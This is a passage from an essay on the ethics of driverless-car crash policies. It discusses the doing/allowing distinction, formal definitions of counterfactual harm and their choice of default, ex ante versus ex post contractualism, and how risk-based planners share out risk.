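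A simple argument for counting a programmed omission as an act is that writing or approving the software is an act, and the car holds its lane by steering. A simple argument against is that the people in the lane would be in just as much danger if no programmer had ever thought about swerving. To decide between these arguments, a designer needs an account of what separates doing harm from allowing it.

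### Bob and the boulder

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard (2023) applies an account of doing harm from her earlier book to driverless cars. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it can be part of the sequence leading to an outcome, rather than only a condition for the sequence to continue. Positive facts, which are facts that something is the case, are substantial. So are facts that contradict what everyone takes for granted. The absence of a motorway bridge's middle span is a negative fact, but drivers take the span for granted, so its absence could be a link in a chain that ends in a death.

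Woollard explains the account with two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In Push, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past in time only by pushing it down a slope where Victor is trapped. He pushes it and it crushes Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would kill him, so he drives on and the boulder crushes Victor.

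In both cases Victor suffers the same death, and Bob would die if he spared him. Yet it seems that Bob may not push the boulder but may refuse to block it. (Woollard suggests that readers who think people may do anything to save their own lives vary the harm that Bob faces. At some point they should find a loss that he may avoid by letting Victor die but not by killing him.) In Push, Bob pushes the boulder, it rolls and it hits Victor, all of which are positive facts. In Non-Interpose, only the fact that his car was not in the way connects Bob to the death. That is a negative fact about something that belongs to him, and a mere condition of the boulder reaching Victor.

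Woollard thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters because of what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type up strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would burden me. The same goes for bodies. People need a constraint against doing harm, which protects victims from what others do to them, and a permission to allow harm, which protects agents from having to put their bodies and belongings at everyone else's service. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard holds that someone personally involved in an emergency must make substantial sacrifices to help.

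Since the constraint and the permission protect different people, one could apply to a car without the other.

### Whether the constraint covers machines

The person in front of a driverless car has the same claim to their body as Victor has to his. But constraints against doing harm normally apply to what other people do. Lightning that strikes a hiker does not violate his rights, and a driverless car is not quite like a person or lightning.

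Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose 2017 chapter Woollard discusses, place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters. They argue that agents must be able to act intentionally, that is, for a reason. This requires attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and those require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for now. If they are right, nobody can blame a machine, and the only moral question about its behaviour is how good or bad the results are. Ideally, machines would then always produce the best results, which in a crash suggests an action weight of 1.

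They don't think it immediately follows that engineers should build such machines. They find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine that will kill Agatha would be less wrong than killing her oneself, since the programmer's intentional action leads to her death. They also argue that building a machine that maximises good results is permissible under certain kinds of uncertainty, even if some acts are wrong whatever their results. The argument about Agatha applies most clearly to a programmer who tells a car to steer into someone, and it is less clear what it implies about one who never tells the car to steer away.

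The philosopher Warren Quinn considered a similar question in a case he called Rescue III. A train is carrying a rescuer to five people in imminent danger of death when he sees a man trapped on the track. He can pull a cord to stop the train, but by the time anyone frees the man, it will be too late to save the five. If he does nothing, the train will run the man over. Quinn nevertheless thought that letting the train continue violates the constraint against doing harm. In his view, people do harm through an object if they control it and intend the harmful thing it does. By that test, a manufacturer does harm through its cars if it could make them swerve but deliberately has them drive on into whoever is in the lane.

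Woollard accepts that people can do harm through objects without moving, but she objects to Quinn's test. In her Rolling Log case, a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy. He could stop it with a large stone, but he does nothing because he wants his enemy hurt. He has control and intention, yet he seems only to allow the harm, even if it is wrong of him. Woollard also imagines a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian and who is too scared to swerve. He doesn't intend the car to continue, but she would still say that he does harm, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

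Her skidding driver is a better guide to the worked example than Quinn's rescuer, because the driver's car is already out of control. If he does harm by failing to steer, the same could be true of whoever people identify with a driverless car. But nobody's relation to a driverless car is quite the same as a driver's relation to an ordinary one.

Woollard uses another case to argue that the constraint must apply to these cars in some form. In Hospital Driverless Car, a car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard says that the car must stop, just as a trolley driver in the same position would have to. The simplest explanation she can find is that driving on counts as doing harm.

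Counting deaths can't explain this verdict, because one person dies either way. As in the transplant case, someone who favours minimising deaths could point to wider effects, such as people being afraid to cross roads. But if the car carried five dying passengers, those effects would have to outweigh a net loss of four lives, and many people would want the car to stop without making that calculation.

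The case also shows a problem with always applying the action weight to swerving, because in Hospital Driverless Car it has to apply to driving straight ahead. If hitting people in the lane also counts as doing harm in the worked example, the weight cancels out, as it did for Foot's driver, so the car swerves however large the weight is.

### Conventions nobody has made yet

When a driverless car causes harm, it is still unclear who has done it. The philosopher Christian List argues that such cars could have beliefs and desires in the sense that companies do, and that designers could one day make the cars morally responsible. If he is right, the constraint applies to the car directly. Nyholm thinks there may be no settled answer to whether some robots are agents. He suggests that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it acts under their supervision, and they can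 be held responsible roughly as the head of a team is.

Woollard doesn't think existing concepts have to supply an answer. Society may need conventions about whose actions a car's behaviour counts as, or may decide to treat the car as an agent even though it isn't one. She thinks the rule for ordinary cars may already be partly conventional, since a driver who sits still counts as doing whatever the car does. She holds that once people establish such a practice, the constraint really applies.

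Still, not every convention would do. A right not to be rained on would be meaningless if held against the clouds, and if it required other people to provide shelter, it would give its holder authority over their bodies. Treating a car as someone's agent has neither result. A convention can also be bad because it has bad practical consequences or stretches the idea of action too far. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a summary for general readers, Woollard calls the precise form of the constraint "as-yet-unsettled".

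Her account suggests another way conventions could matter, though she doesn't discuss it. A negative fact becomes substantial when it contradicts what people take for granted. Nobody now expects a car to swerve to reduce deaths, so a car's failure to do so is at most a missing condition. If most cars swerved and pedestrians came to rely on it, the same failure could become part of a chain leading to a death, and a manufacturer that had not changed its software could then be doing harm.

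### Why an empty car may not stand by

Bob may let Victor die because Bob's own life is at stake, but an empty car has no life to lose and doesn't own its body as a person does. List thinks machines could have rights as a university does, but only where this serves the interests of beings who matter in themselves. Woollard finds this plausible, and can't see how a car's having a right to let people die would serve anyone's interests.

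Woollard applies the point to a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcycle will kill them, but the car can instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. Keeling thought it too demanding to require the car to intervene. She asks who would bear the demand if the car is empty. The programmers already have to decide what it will do, and making it accelerate needn't involve more work than making it brake.

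She allows some exceptions. If people disagree about whether intervening is legal, programmers or owners could face prosecution for an unjust killing. Teaching a car to intervene in this case might also make it behave badly in other cases. She thinks that, without such problems, regulators could reasonably require cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using the road.

Woollard doesn't decide whether it would be permissible to kill the motorcyclist, and the constraint against doing harm may still protect him. A human driver might be permitted to intervene without having to. But on her argument, if an empty car may intervene, it generally should, because there is usually no one whose body or life would justify letting it hold back. Designers therefore can't avoid deciding whether intervention is permissible by calling it optional.

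A car that places itself in the path of a crash puts any passengers at risk. Woollard points out that the passengers aren't being required to sacrifice themselves, or to do anything, because the car moves and carries them with it. Their protection is a constraint against others putting them in danger while they are inside something that is being used to save someone else. For a human driver, the same protection would be a permission to allow harm.

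Antti Kauppinen's conclusion is less favourable to passengers. He argues that people who use driverless cars are responsible for creating the danger, so the cars should shift risk from outsiders to their users. Woollard agrees that this responsibility matters, but suggests that it may matter indirectly, as part of the reason for saying that the user does harm when the car does.

### Measuring harm against a default

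Computer scientists have run into the act-omission distinction while trying to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate. Saying that an option harms someone usually means that it leaves them worse off than the default outcome would have.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. An algorithm that looks only at survival rates can't tell the treatments apart, whereas doctors prefer the first.

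To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. The expected harm of an option is the average of

max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(option)),

where *U* is how well off the person is. The maximum ensures that only losses count as harm, and a matching formula counts gains as benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the option and the default. A machine can then be made averse to harm by subtracting an extra penalty, *λ* times the expected harm, from the expected utility.

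In a drug-dosing model, the researchers found that lowering the dose from the most effective level could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. They also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective that considers only outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, meaning actions for which an alternative would do at least as well on average with less harm. Minimising expected deaths is such an objective. But the proof holds for whatever default the designer has picked, so it doesn't help the designer choose one.

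The penalty is the action weight in another form. Suppose that a death is a loss of 1, that the designer adds up harm over everyone at risk, and that the default is for the car to stay in its lane. Staying then counts as harming nobody, although it leads to one expected death. Swerving harms the 20-year-old by 0.6 expected deaths and benefits the two 80-year-olds by 1.0 in total. The car swerves if (1 + *λ*) × 0.6 is less than 1.0. This is the formula from the worked example, with *w* equal to 1 + *λ*.

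If the default is instead that no car came, all three people would have been safe, so anyone the car kills is harmed.

| Default outcome | Expected harm from staying | Expected harm from swerving | When the car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps its course | 0 | 0.6 | If the action weight is below 1.67 |
| No car came | 1.0 | 0.6 | Whatever the action weight |
| The car swerves, following its maker's policy | 1.0 | 0 | If the action weight is 1 or more |

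The same people die in every row, so a designer can't use the definition of harm to determine whether staying in lane is an act or an omission. The designer already settles that question when choosing the default.

Woollard's hospital case is a good reason not to use the default in the first row for every crash. If the default is that the car keeps its course, driving over the trapped pedestrian counts as harming nobody, and stopping counts as harming the passenger. If the default is instead that no car came, the pedestrian lives and the passenger dies without a lift to hospital. Stopping then counts as harming nobody and driving on counts as killing the pedestrian, which fits her verdict.

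The "no car came" default also gives a sensible reading of Keeling's case. The motorcycle would have hit the crowd even without the driverless car, so braking harms nobody, while accelerating kills a man who would otherwise have survived. Under this default, a car is like Foot's driver when it is the source of the danger, and like Thomson's bystander when the danger comes from elsewhere.

### What a person can expect

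Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that if harm is measured against a default action, someone who takes that action can never do harm. A doctor following the guidelines might prescribe a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction much worse than the illness. If prescribing the drug is the default, then by this measure the doctor has harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that for this question the default should be no treatment. The reply is fair, but it relies on the person doing the calculation to choose a suitable default. A manufacturer that treated its own crash policy as the default, as in the last row of the table, could never be found to have harmed anyone by following it.

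Beckers and colleagues judge harm against a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if they end up below that level and the event caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their example is a waiter who gets no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is plausibly to receive one, so the customer has harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the customer has only failed to benefit him.

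Their main example is a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The driver would need up to 10 seconds to take control, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him, but much less severely than doing nothing would have. If the default is that the driver is unhurt, the car has harmed him. But it has not *strictly* harmed him, because the only alternative in the manufacturer's model was worse. The driver replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he is right that he could have swerved, the car has strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which options the model includes as well as on its default.

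In the worked example, the default is that pedestrians can expect to cross a road alive, so staying in lane harms the two people there and swerving harms the third. A designer could restore the act-omission distinction by giving people already in danger a lower default than people who are safe. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, uses defaults to avoid the conclusion that a hospital should kidnap a man called Billy to save five lives. If the default for the five is to remain ill, leaving them untreated does them no harm.

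Richens and colleagues think this approach counts too many cases as harm. They imagine an officer who could try to rescue a drowning soldier. If he tries, one sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, another will. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed the soldier, even though intuitively he could not have saved him. This is because the test allows us to suppose that the officer attempted the rescue and the first sniper still did not fire.

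Later work has mostly kept some kind of reference point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the default level as a starting point for writing safety requirements, and describes it as the expected or "normal" level in a situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a comparison between any two actions, but counts someone as harmed only when the action that is better on average turns out worse for them. Swerving is better on average in the worked example, so this definition counts the 20-year-old as harmed but not the people who would die if the car didn't swerve.

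### Moving the default

Comparing options in pairs causes a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud demonstrate it in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) with an invented trial of tuberculosis treatments. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a complete cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth get 1, five-sixths get 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get 2, half get 5 | 3.5 |
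| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths get 3, one-sixth get 6 | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

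The same could happen with software updates. If a manufacturer judges each version of its crash software against the previous one, every update could pass even if the latest version does worse than the first. Keeping one default for all versions would prevent such a cycle, but the manufacturer would have to justify that default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which never produces a cycle. But the two treatments in the first example are equally good by their measure, even though one kills people who would have recovered.

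### When doing nothing is the baseline

Researchers who try to stop machines from causing unwanted side effects also need a default, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they often use a scenario in which the machine takes no action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes a world in which the machine has done nothing since the start from one in which it does nothing only from now on. The second is close to the car keeping its course. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a version of the first in which nobody ever turned the machine on, much like "no car came".

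A machine penalized for any difference between the world as it is and the world as it would be had the machine never acted may undo its own good work. If it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, for example, it can reduce the difference by putting the vase back. Comparing each step with inaction from that moment removes this incentive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise comparison partly because it guarantees that not acting incurs no penalty.

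That guarantee assumes that inaction is harmless, which is the point in dispute when a car is about to hit someone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that the stepwise baseline may make machines inclined to do nothing "precisely when safety demands that they act". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that inaction is not always a safe policy. A car travelling at 100 km/h has no obvious way of doing nothing, because staying in its lane requires steering, and if its software stops sending commands, it may leave the road at the next bend.

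### Asimov's clause on inaction

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics seems to reject the act-omission distinction, since it forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The law fits Woollard's conclusion about empty cars, because a robot in Bob's place, having no life to lose, would have to block the boulder.

The clause is less useful in the worked example. The car injures the 20-year-old if it swerves, and if it stays in its lane, it either injures the two 80-year-olds or lets them come to harm. Both options break the law, which has no rule for deciding which breach is worse. A designer could treat the breaches as equal and have the car minimise expected deaths. The designer could also put the ban on injuring first. The car would then stay in its lane if staying counts as inaction, so its choice would depend on the distinction the clause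 was supposed to make unnecessary.

The clause is also ambiguous about what it forbids. Richens and colleagues quote Asimov's later "zeroth law", which extends the same rule to humanity as a whole, and ask whether "allow" refers to causing harm by inaction or to failing to benefit. If it covers every failure to benefit, an empty robot taxi could never wait for a customer while it could be helping someone, anywhere. If it covers only harm measured against a default, whether a robot breaks the clause again depends on the default chosen. When the default is inaction, a robot that does nothing can't cause harm, so the clause forbids nothing.

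### Who may choose the default

Neither group that proposed a formal definition claims to know the right default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about it. Leaving the choice to the practitioner may be acceptable in a research model, but for a car the practitioner probably works for the manufacturer. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland have recommended that legal responsibility for crashes pass from drivers to manufacturers, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to prefer a default under which their cars count as having done no harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute after a diagnostic system misses a tumour. The patient's family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital considers only what could have happened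 under its policy of using the system.

A default can be based on custom, as with the waiter's tip, but customs can be unjust. In a city where drivers seldom stop for pedestrians, someone on a crossing has little reason to expect to get across safely. If the default were based on what usually happens there, running her over would look less harmful than it would in a city with careful drivers.

Duty is a better basis for judging omissions. Richens and colleagues say that a bystander with no duty of care doesn't harm a patient by leaving them untreated, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing blame among automated systems, similarly counts an omission as a cause only when there was a duty to act. This works when the duty is clear, such as a duty to brake for a red light. It can't settle whether a car must steer towards one person to spare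 two, because people disagree about whether that duty exists.

Another proposal, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* attributes to Kosoy, compares a machine with one that always hands decisions to a human. For a car, that would mean giving control back to the driver. But Bob might have needed 10 seconds to take over and his car had only 8, and an empty car has nobody to give control to.

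For a car's own crashes, the best general default is probably to compare the outcome with what would have happened if no car had come. Pedestrians would have been safe without the car, and they had no say in the manufacturer's choice of policy. Since everyone on or near a road may be at risk, a regulator has a better claim than a manufacturer to set this default, as a condition of letting driverless cars use public roads. German law does not currently require it.

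People who want special protection for bystanders may still object. Under this default, the action weight can't favour a café customer over a pedestrian in the lane, because both would otherwise have been safe. A rule that spares the customer even when more people die would need another basis, such as that she was not involved in traffic.

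## Whether setting a rule in advance differs from choosing a victim

If a driverless car swerves and kills a café customer, its manufacturer might tell her family that it never chose her, because it wrote a general rule long before the crash, when she could just as easily have been one of the people the rule would save. The manufacturer is judging the rule ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom the car will hit. The family can instead judge it ex post, by what happened to the actual victim.

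### Six people who could be standing anywhere

Suppose six people take up positions at random, five in a car's lane and one on the pavement. Each person has a 5/6 chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. Since none of them knows where they will stand, all six would prefer the car to swerve.

This leads to the same rule as minimising expected deaths, but nobody has to accept that five deaths are worse than one, because each person compares only their own two prospects. Taurek, who refused to add up losses, could therefore still accept a policy of sending the ship to the crowded end of the island.

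In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2016) applies the idea to morality in general. He argues that people should do what is in everybody's expected interests, even when a constraint on killing would forbid it. He reasons that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing with her alone, and that many dealings with individuals can add up to a dealing with a group.

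In Hare's version of the footbridge case, six people are in suitcases, one on the bridge and five on the track, and nobody knows who is where. *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem* describes how he imagines telephoning all six to ask whether to push the suitcase off the bridge. Pushing would lower everyone's chance of dying, so they all have reason to say yes. A critic can object that the person on the bridge would say no if they knew where they were.

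Kowalczyk (2022) contrasts two cases that each involve three people and the same physical act. In Opaque Footbridge, nobody knows who is in which suitcase, and pushing lowers each person's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3. In Transparent Footbridge, everyone knows, so the person on the bridge has nothing to gain from being pushed.

These cases are awkward for anyone who wants cars to swerve but agrees with Thomson that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge. If improving everyone's prospects is enough to justify the swerve, it also seems to justify pushing the suitcase, and even Harris's survival lottery.

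### A general rule and a hijacked plane

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) relied on the ex ante argument when it said that general programming to reduce injuries might be justifiable if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. The Commission still rejected offsetting victims against one another.

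The Commission also compared crash-avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did all it reasonably could to minimise the risk. This comparison is less helpful, because the airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that swerves into a pedestrian may be doing what its designers intended.

In his interview with the Technical University of Munich, Lütge explained why he thought the 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft did not rule out programming cars to reduce casualties. He said that a hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, while those who write general programming don't know who the victims will be.

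But the law the court struck down was also a general rule. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane, and the frequent flyers who challenged it had only a tiny chance of being on one. Lütge could reply that a minister would still have had to decide about an actual planeload of people. But that reply would make an automatic missile system easier to justify than a minister's order, which seems the wrong way round. Kirchmair's argument that road users face similar dangers distinguishes the cases better, if the dangers really are similar.

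### Someone who is always on the pavement

In the example with six people, suppose one person's chance of being on the pavement is *q*. Her risk of dying is 1 − *q* if the car stays in its lane and *q* if it swerves. Swerving lowers her risk only if *q* is less than one half.

| Person | Chance of being on the pavement | Risk if the car stays | Risk if it swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six people placed at random | 16.7% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
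| Someone usually on the pavement | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Each of the five others | 8% | 92% | 8% |
| Someone always on the pavement | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Each of the five others | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Five people die if the car stays on course and one dies if it swerves, however the six came to be in their positions. But all six have reason to support a rule of swerving only if their positions are random. If one woman is always on the pavement, the rule takes her from no risk to certain death, so the manufacturer can't truthfully tell her that it was in her interest.

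Real people's circumstances vary less sharply. A woman who runs a pavement kiosk spends most of her day beside traffic, but she also crosses roads, where a rule that spares the larger group might save her. If the rule lowers a commuter's yearly risk of death from 40 to 30 in a million and hers from 40 to 39, both gain. That is enough for Hare, but the rule fails the Commission's condition because they don't gain equally. If her risk rose to 42 in a million, the rule could still save lives overall because commuters far outnumber kiosk owners. Its supporters would then have to argue that fewer deaths are better, because they could no longer say that everyone would agree to it.

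A designer could try to regain everyone's agreement by letting cars swerve within the carriageway but never onto the pavement. More people would die in some crashes, but nobody would face a new danger merely because they spend their time beside the road.

### Frick's vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick has developed the ex ante view as a form of contractualism, the theory, associated with Scanlon, that an action is right if it is justifiable to every individual. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticises Frick's view and explains it with one of Frick's own examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

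- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each will have a permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify by their genes.

About 1,000 children will die with either the second or the third vaccine. Someone who judges ex post prefers the first vaccine to both, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third.

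To defend this order, he considers one child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is worth 8 to her, and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. If some of them die, the people who chose the second vaccine can still say that they did what was best for each child given what they knew. If they had chosen the third, they couldn't say that to the children they knew it would fail.

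People who are equally likely to be anywhere on the road are like the children who receive the second vaccine, while the woman who is always on the pavement is like a child for whom the third is certain to fail. Frick also considers a vaccine that will fail for certain children who could be identified only by a very expensive test. He thinks it is permissible to use the vaccine without the test, because there are justifiable limits on what people must spend to find out more. A manufacturer would have a weaker excuse, since a cheap travel survey could show who spends most of their time beside roads.

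Frick's view doesn't always favour minimising deaths, however. In another case, a miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could lower the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would prevent two expected deaths. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has a claim as strong as his. If there were 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would mean failing to prevent 20 expected deaths. Frick admits that his theory then "goes too far" and needs to be supplemented by other principles.

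In the earlier choice between a cyclist with a 60% risk of death and 20 bus passengers with a 5% risk each, the car would spare the cyclist if it applied Frick's comparison at the moment of the crash. But suppose the manufacturer makes the comparison while writing the rule, when each of the 21 people is equally likely to be the cyclist. Hitting the cyclist then gives everyone a 2.9% risk, compared with 4.8% for hitting the bus, so they would all prefer the car to hit the cyclist. The ex ante view therefore doesn't settle what the car should do until its supporters say when to make the comparison.

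### A victim everyone could foresee

Rüger's main objection uses a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it would kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass, and shots at them would permanently disfigure the people inside but leave their lives worth 9.5 out of 10. The villain will kill everyone unless someone tells him whether to shoot at the one box or the 25.

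If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will spare her, because nobody else could lose nearly as much. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 when the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others, so Frick's view favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make a difference, since one person will still die to spare others a much smaller harm.

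With these figures, killing one person gives everyone better prospects whenever it spares more than 20 others. A contractualist would not normally let the number of people with minor injuries outweigh a death. Lütge said a car shouldn't kill one person when it could merely graze several. The ex ante argument supports him when only a few people are at risk of injury, but not when the car could leave a coach full of passengers permanently scarred.

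A manufacturer with a large fleet can be almost certain that a swerving rule will eventually kill somebody who was outside the car's path, without knowing who. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* distinguishes a definite standpoint, which we know belongs to an actual person, from an indefinite one, which might belong to nobody. The paper argues that contractualists should give priority to definite standpoints because only actual people can have the kind of reasons that contractualism recognises. The future victim of a swerve appears to have a definite standpoint in a large fleet, but an indefinite one in a short trial of ten cars, where there might never be such a victim.

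The ex post view refutes the claim that nobody could complain about a swerving rule, but it doesn't show that the car should stay in its lane. If the car stays, five people die whom another rule would have saved, and their deaths were just as foreseeable. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so he could still favour the five. An opponent of swerving has to show that the person on the pavement has a stronger complaint than the five do, perhaps because the car would be killing her and only letting them die.

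The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to identified people over statistical ones, and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live with. A regulator who followed this proposal would have to consider both the kiosk owner's yearly risk and the harm to the person a car eventually kills.

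### From the design office to the road

*The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a timeline to the case of the three suitcases. At 12:00 nobody knows who is where, but everyone will look out by 13:00, and the trolley arrives at 13:15. At noon all three have reason to support pushing the one on the bridge, but by 13:00 that person has every reason to object.

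Somebody who thought that pushing was permissible only while nobody knew who the victim would be might start at noon and then have to stop once the victim was known. The post rejects two ways to avoid this. One is to foresee the change of mind and not start, and the other is to continue because of the earlier commitment.

A similar change happens with cars. The rule might be in everyone's interest when a manufacturer writes it, but by the time a car is about to swerve, it is about to hit a particular woman. Frick's test for a procedure that unfolds over time is, roughly, that each action must be justifiable when somebody performs it. A human driver who had promised to follow the rule would have to justify swerving into her. When software makes the car swerve, it is unclear whether anyone is performing a further action at that moment. That depends on whose action the swerve is, and Woollard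 thought we might need a convention to settle this.

Automation can ensure that the car follows the rule, but that doesn't make the rule easier to justify. If a machine were certain to push the suitcase at 13:15, the person inside would have as much reason to complain as if a human pushed it.

### Those who created the danger

Even if everyone started with the same risk, some people might have a weaker claim to protection because of what they did. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that a car should take account of who is responsible for the danger, as well as how likely and how serious the harm is. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, but she could steer onto a footpath where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not endanger him to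 save the students.

He argues that the students are liable to bear the risk, meaning that it wouldn't wrong them if the risk fell on them instead of Sven. He isn't claiming that they deserve to die. They chose to do something that foreseeably endangered people, and it would be unfair to make Sven bear the risk they created. In a harm calculation, a designer could represent this by giving each student's death a lower weight than Sven's. If all the deaths were certain, any weight below one third of his would keep the truck on the road.

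Liability comes in degrees. Kauppinen discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive and knew that driving carries some risk. Kauppinen thinks that if the pedestrian could save her life by redirecting the car so that he loses a leg and she loses a finger, she should. The driver would bear most of the harm, but she would bear some because his liability is low. If the driver were the only person who could get a heart attack patient to hospital in time, he would probably not be liable at all.

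Kauppinen concludes that driverless cars should shift risk to their users. This would protect the woman on the pavement when the alternative is to endanger the car's passenger, but generally not when the alternative is to hit five pedestrians in the lane who had done nothing reckless. Some users could also have an excuse, since a blind man who has no other way to travel has less choice about using the car than someone who dislikes driving.

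Despite the last part of Rule 9, the Ethics Commission was more protective of users. It didn't think their safety automatically ranks below that of others, and it objected to requiring them to give up their lives. Its example was a driver on a hillside who must choose between going over a cliff and driving towards children in the road. The Commission warned that if a programmer makes that choice for him, he no longer decides for himself in a matter of life and death.

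Kauppinen's theory also requires information that a car will seldom have. The car's sensors may detect three people in the road without showing whether they were racing, running from an attacker or chasing a child. Kauppinen accepts that humans are better at judging responsibility and counts this as a reason to restrict driverless cars where they often meet pedestrians and human drivers, though he would weigh it against the lives the cars could save. But Ricky interprets the situation partly from the men's appearance. A car that did the same would be guessing responsibility from looks, which would be hard to reconcile with Rule 9's ban on using personal features.

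### How a planner shares out risk

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics*, Davnall (2019) thinks it is a mistake to decide which outcomes are best and deal with risk afterwards. She takes an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a sports stadium exposes construction workers to a small risk of death, but it isn't exchanging their lives for entertainment. The city has to decide how much to spend on their safety, and it can't do that without considering risk.

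The software that plans a car's movements makes similar decisions all the time, as a sequence of small choices rather than one big one. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) expected driverless cars to use a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car's information about the road is always incomplete, so the software assigns probabilities to the possible states. It chooses the action with the best expected result, giving less weight to later results, and then updates the probabilities from what the sensors detect.

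A risk-based planner can work in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds.
2. It predicts where other people and vehicles might move, and estimates the probability of hitting each of them on each path.
3. It multiplies each probability by an estimate of how severe the collision would be.
4. It gives each path a cost, follows the start of the cheapest one and repeats the process with new information.

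If severity means the chance of dying in a collision, multiplying it by the chance of a collision gives a person's risk of death. For example, 50 collisions per billion manoeuvres, each with a 10% chance of killing the cyclist, would mean a risk of death of 5 per billion manoeuvres. Using age to estimate severity would bring back the problem of frailty.

The simplest cost is the total risk, which is the number of expected deaths. A designer could add a term for inequality and another for the worst-off person:

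cost = *t* × (total risk) + *e* × (highest risk − lowest risk) + *m* × (highest risk).

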